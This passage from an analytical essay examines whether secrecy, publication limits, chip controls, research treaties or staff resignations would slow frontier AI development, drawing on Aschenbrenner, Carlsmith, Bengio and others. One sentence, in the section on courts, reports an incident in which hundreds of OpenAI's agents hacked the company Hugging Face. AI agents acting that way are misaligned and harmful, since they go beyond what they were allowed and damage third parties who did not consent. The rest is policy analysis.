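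$$\varphi=1-\frac{p}{1-(1-p)^N}$$

If three labs each have an 80% chance of finding an easy improvement, secrecy reduces their progress on such improvements by 19%, and an average of 2.4 labs do the work of finding each one. If the improvement is harder and each lab has only a 20% chance, secrecy reduces their progress by 59%, and the average falls to 1.2 labs. Labs that keep secrets therefore mostly duplicate each other's easy discoveries and miss the hard ones.

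These figures compare complete openness with complete secrecy. The leading American labs already publish little. Much of the loss from secrecy has therefore already happened, and methods have kept improving quickly. Labs still learn from university research, Chinese companies' papers and new recruits. Cutting off those sources would probably reduce the leading labs' progress in methods by much less than half. The quarter I used in my table is a guess, and would mean a delay of one or two months for each year of progress.

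The effects depend on who does the withholding.

| Policy | Work that others repeat | Effect on the frontier | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lab goes silent | That lab's discoveries | Very small | The silent lab, usually for months |
| All leading labs go silent | Many of the easier discoveries | A modest slowdown | The lab with the most compute |
| One government restricts publication | Its labs' discoveries, in other countries | Small, and possibly a speed-up if its labs share secrets | Approved labs at home |
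| Several governments restrict research itself | Whatever secret projects can manage | Potentially large | Anyone who cheats or stays out |

If only one lab stops publishing, it can still read what everyone else publishes, so its own work hardly suffers. The frontier loses only the improvements that others would have made to that lab's discoveries and then shared, though that loss can occasionally be large. If Google had kept the Transformer to itself in 2017, OpenAI would not have had it for GPT.

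If all the leading labs stop publishing, universities and small companies lose the most, and the lab with the most compute is hurt least. If American labs stop but Chinese developers continue, the American labs can keep learning from them without giving anything back, which mostly increases the American lead.

Government secrecy doesn't necessarily slow research either. If a government made today's labs share their secrets with each other but no one else, as American physicists did with their fission papers during World War II, it would end much of the labs' duplicated work and could speed up frontier research. To slow progress, a government would have to limit the research itself.

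### What a longer lead is good for

Some people want secrecy mainly because it changes who leads. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this in 2024. He argued that American labs' algorithmic secrets could be worth as much as a 10- to 100-fold increase in compute, and that poor security was handing them to China. He thought only a few dozen people at a lab need to know the details of any one breakthrough, so the lab could vet and monitor those people. He pointed out that trading firms keep their methods secret, even though a former employee could give away a firm's whole advantage in an hour.

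Aschenbrenner accepted that strict security might slow American labs by around 10%. He thought each lab would resist it because competitors might not do the same, but that the country would be better off moving slightly slower and keeping its lead than losing it. His policy was meant to protect that lead, but a 10% slowdown would also delay frontier AI by about a month a year.

If efficiency grows sixfold a year, a secret as useful as a tenfold increase in compute would give a lead of about 15 months, roughly twice the average lag of Chinese models. Aschenbrenner could reply that the gap is shorter because the secrets leaked, as he warned they would. But the gap would also be short if Chinese researchers made the same discoveries themselves, as DeepSeek may have done with reasoning models, and better security would not prevent that.

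In 2017 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a different reason for caution about openness, which is that sharing research would probably bring competitors closer together as well as speed up AI development. With a year's lead, a developer can pause to make its system safe without losing its place, which it can't do if rivals are close behind. By this argument, secrecy might make AI safer even if secrecy itself didn't slow the frontier, as long as the leader used its lead to slow down.

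Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, uses the phrase "burning a lead" for a leading developer using its lead to slow down. In an essay on restraining AI development, from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he notes that the developer can do this only for as long as its lead lasts. That may not be long if everyone is racing to build up a lead. The leader also has to want to stop, and its competitors have to believe that it has stopped.

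Carlsmith uses an example of two countries to show why it matters what each believes the other is doing. Suppose the risk of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, you have a strong reason to rush too. But if it is holding back, rushing lowers humanity's chance of survival from 90% to 50%. Holding back is then the better choice if a shared future is worth more to you than about 56% (0.5/0.9) of one your country controls.

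Each country's best choice therefore depends on what it thinks the other is doing, and secrecy makes that harder to find out. A country that can't see its rival's research may assume the worst and rush.

More openness doesn't always help, however. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, describes a mathematical model of two firms racing towards disaster. If they hardly trust each other, they always race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to the end. Better monitoring can then make things worse at first, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Stopping becomes the safe choice for both only when monitoring is fast enough. The firms in this model are idealised, but the result is a reason to doubt that a little more transparency is always better than secrecy.

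Cottier's study of GPT-3 supports the more modest step of delaying a paper by some months when the concern is how many groups can build a dangerous model. But he estimates that even if OpenAI had never disclosed GPT-3, the next developer would have been delayed by only about six months.

### Limiting research or limiting chips

People who want to slow AI development everywhere usually try to restrict chips first. Carlsmith explains that chips are a better target than ideas because only a few companies, such as ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan, can make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them, and because large data centres are hard to hide. A small group of researchers working on an algorithm needs much less equipment, so another country would struggle to tell whether the project existed.

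But a limit on chips becomes less effective as methods improve. Carlsmith considers a leader that pauses while a rival with a tenth of its compute continues. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, the rival catches up in a little over two years, or about four and a half if it has a hundredth of the compute. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, as the newer estimate suggests, catching up takes about 15 months or 31 months. Carlsmith expects progress to slow during a pause because researchers would have less compute for experiments, though AI that does research could speed it up again.

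Restricting knowledge could make the most difference if a treaty stopped compute from growing. While compute keeps growing fivefold a year, halving the rate at which methods improve means that a year's progress takes only three or four months longer. If compute stopped growing, all further progress would have to come from better methods, so halving their rate of improvement would double the time each advance takes. A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would then need more than four years, instead of two, to make up for the difference with better methods. Limits on knowledge are therefore a weak substitute for limits on chips, but they could keep limits on chips effective for much longer.

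The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has proposed a treaty under which countries led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and restrict research that could get around those limits. Because the treaty would prevent some of the work, it wouldn't depend on companies keeping secrets from each other.

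Carlsmith has two main objections to restricting research worldwide. To be confident nobody was breaking the rules, governments would need surveillance so intrusive that it would be dangerous in itself. And if a treaty allowed countries to resume development once they could show it was safe, they would have to show inspectors how their systems worked, and some inspectors might pass the details to a secret project at home. He thinks limits on compute could still hold for at least a few years, and that these would be the most valuable years for safety research.

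By his estimates, even a short delay could be worthwhile. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at 0.1%. If safe superintelligence would end both dangers, waiting another year is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on which danger matters more. This assumes that everyone waits and that somebody uses the time to make AI safer. If labs spend the delay repeating each other's experiments, the risk might fall very little.

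The AI Futures Project has proposed almost the opposite of secrecy. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that its plan would delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing labs to be more transparent, and spreading power among more companies and countries. A member of METR's staff describes the central idea, "total research transparency," on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Roughly, everyone could see anything that one AI researcher can see, and anyone could run the same experiments, but the models' parameters and customers' data would stay protected.

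Such openness would make rules much easier to enforce. METR currently has to justify each question it asks a company, then wait while lawyers decide what it may publish. If outsiders could see everything, they could check for themselves whether a company was following the rules, and competing researchers would quickly spot violations. But Planned Obsolescence admits that the plan would wipe out extremely valuable company secrets and give up much of the American lead over China.

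Some critics think the plan is far too lenient on research. They argue that if scientists can still share ideas freely, one of them may publish an algorithm so efficient that people could build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, which would make limits on giant data centres useless. They would rather punish people for spreading such ideas, as governments do with nuclear and some radar technology.

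The plan's defenders reply that governments would see all research, could ban anything that looked dangerous, and would steer companies towards progress that depends on large amounts of compute. Companies would also have less reason to look for breakthroughs they couldn't keep to themselves. And if both governments secretly held an extremely efficient algorithm, either could run it without the other noticing, so keeping it from the public wouldn't make an agreement between them more stable.

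Sharing does speed up research, as the critics say. Complete openness would end most of the duplication between labs, and companies have shared valuable ideas before without being able to profit from them, as Google did with the Transformer. The plan could therefore speed up research unless the bans work. However, most of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues identified came from methods that need a lot of compute to be worthwhile. A breakthrough that makes large data centres unnecessary would break that pattern. One variant of the plan would ban all compute-heavy AI research, and inspectors could check compliance without learning any algorithms.

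### Why American courts might block a research ban

American law makes it hard for the government to stop people from publishing ideas. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines what would happen if the government tried to classify AI research. Mark worked with an AI safety group in Boston and Scher works at MIRI, so they are sympathetic to restrictions.

They expect courts to treat classification as a "prior restraint", a government ban on speech before it happens, which courts presume is unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. It couldn't show this in 1971 for the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, so the *New York Times* was free to print them.

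In 1979, the US government asked a court to stop a magazine called *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The judge agreed, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on it. The case is the closest precedent for classifying AI research, and it also shows how easily secret information can become public during a legal dispute.

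In 1979 everybody knew what a hydrogen bomb could do. When Mark and Scher wrote, AI had caused no comparable destruction, and they doubted that courts would accept a speculative risk as enough. The government could now point to real incidents. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) mentions one in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face. But it is much harder to show that publishing a particular training method would lead to harm than to show that a finished system caused it.

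First Amendment protection also depends on what the government wants to restrict. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a licence to publish an encryption program. A district court held that the program was a form of speech, but the appeals court did not extend this to object code, the version that only a machine reads. Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which researchers write and discuss, but probably not a model's parameters, which are instructions to a machine. Companies' research might get weaker protection than universities'.

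American free-speech law probably makes it easier to control finished models than the knowledge behind them. A government could require a licence to release a model if it set clear standards, decided promptly, let developers appeal to a court, and accepted the burden of justifying any refusal. Licensing would limit what rivals could copy from products but leave them free to publish and rediscover methods. The law also doesn't stop companies from keeping secrets or prevent restrictions in China.

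### When staff refuse to do the work

Researchers can also withhold their own skill. In an October open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) urged safety-minded staff to quit. He rejects the argument that each company must build advanced AI first because only it would use the technology responsibly, and he thinks safety work inside the labs isn't slowing the race enough. He acknowledges that people who stay have far more information and resources than outsiders. He also wants recruits for organisations such as LawZero, his Montreal non-profit, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design.

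An obvious objection is that the labs would replace anyone who left. Greenblatt's model of software progress gives an idea of what is at stake. In their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired, mention that 394 of the company's employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Suppose that all 394 were researchers, which is unlikely, and that they left a research staff of 2,000. With the same compute, software progress would fall by about 11%:

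$$1-\left(\frac{1606}{2000}\right)^{0.55}\approx 0.11$$

The lab would lose about 1.4 months of progress over a year, or around three weeks if it replaced everyone after six months. This estimate assumes all researchers are equally useful. Losing the few people who decide which experiments deserve the most compute could delay the lab much longer. But xAI lost at least half of its founding team and still came close to the frontier, and AI is taking over more of the work.

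When people leave the industry, the total supply shrinks for a while, because a lab that fills its vacancies by hiring from another lab leaves that lab short of people instead. People who move from one frontier lab to another only change who leads. If those who leave come mostly from the most cautious lab, their departure could help its less cautious rivals.

The people most likely to answer Bengio's call are those who already work on safety. Their departure might barely slow the development of more capable models while leaving fewer people to make them safe. One participant in the online discussion *Do you think it would be better if no one who worked at OpenAI / Anthropic / Deepmind worked on safety?* argues that safety researchers inside a lab can at least see what is going on, and that colleagues who eat lunch with someone worried about the risks probably take those risks more seriously.

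Staff can also put pressure on a lab without leaving it. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, important colleagues who remained at the company publicly supported his view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. A company couldn't replace hundreds of people at once, so a credible threat that they will leave together might influence it more than individual resignations. But employees have to feel safe enough to organise, and Korbak and colleagues write that their dismissal has made people they used to work with afraid to speak.

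Researchers who leave a lab can also spread knowledge instead of withholding it. Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, an independent evaluator. The move probably does little to slow Anthropic's research, but it gives METR someone who knows how a frontier lab works from the inside.
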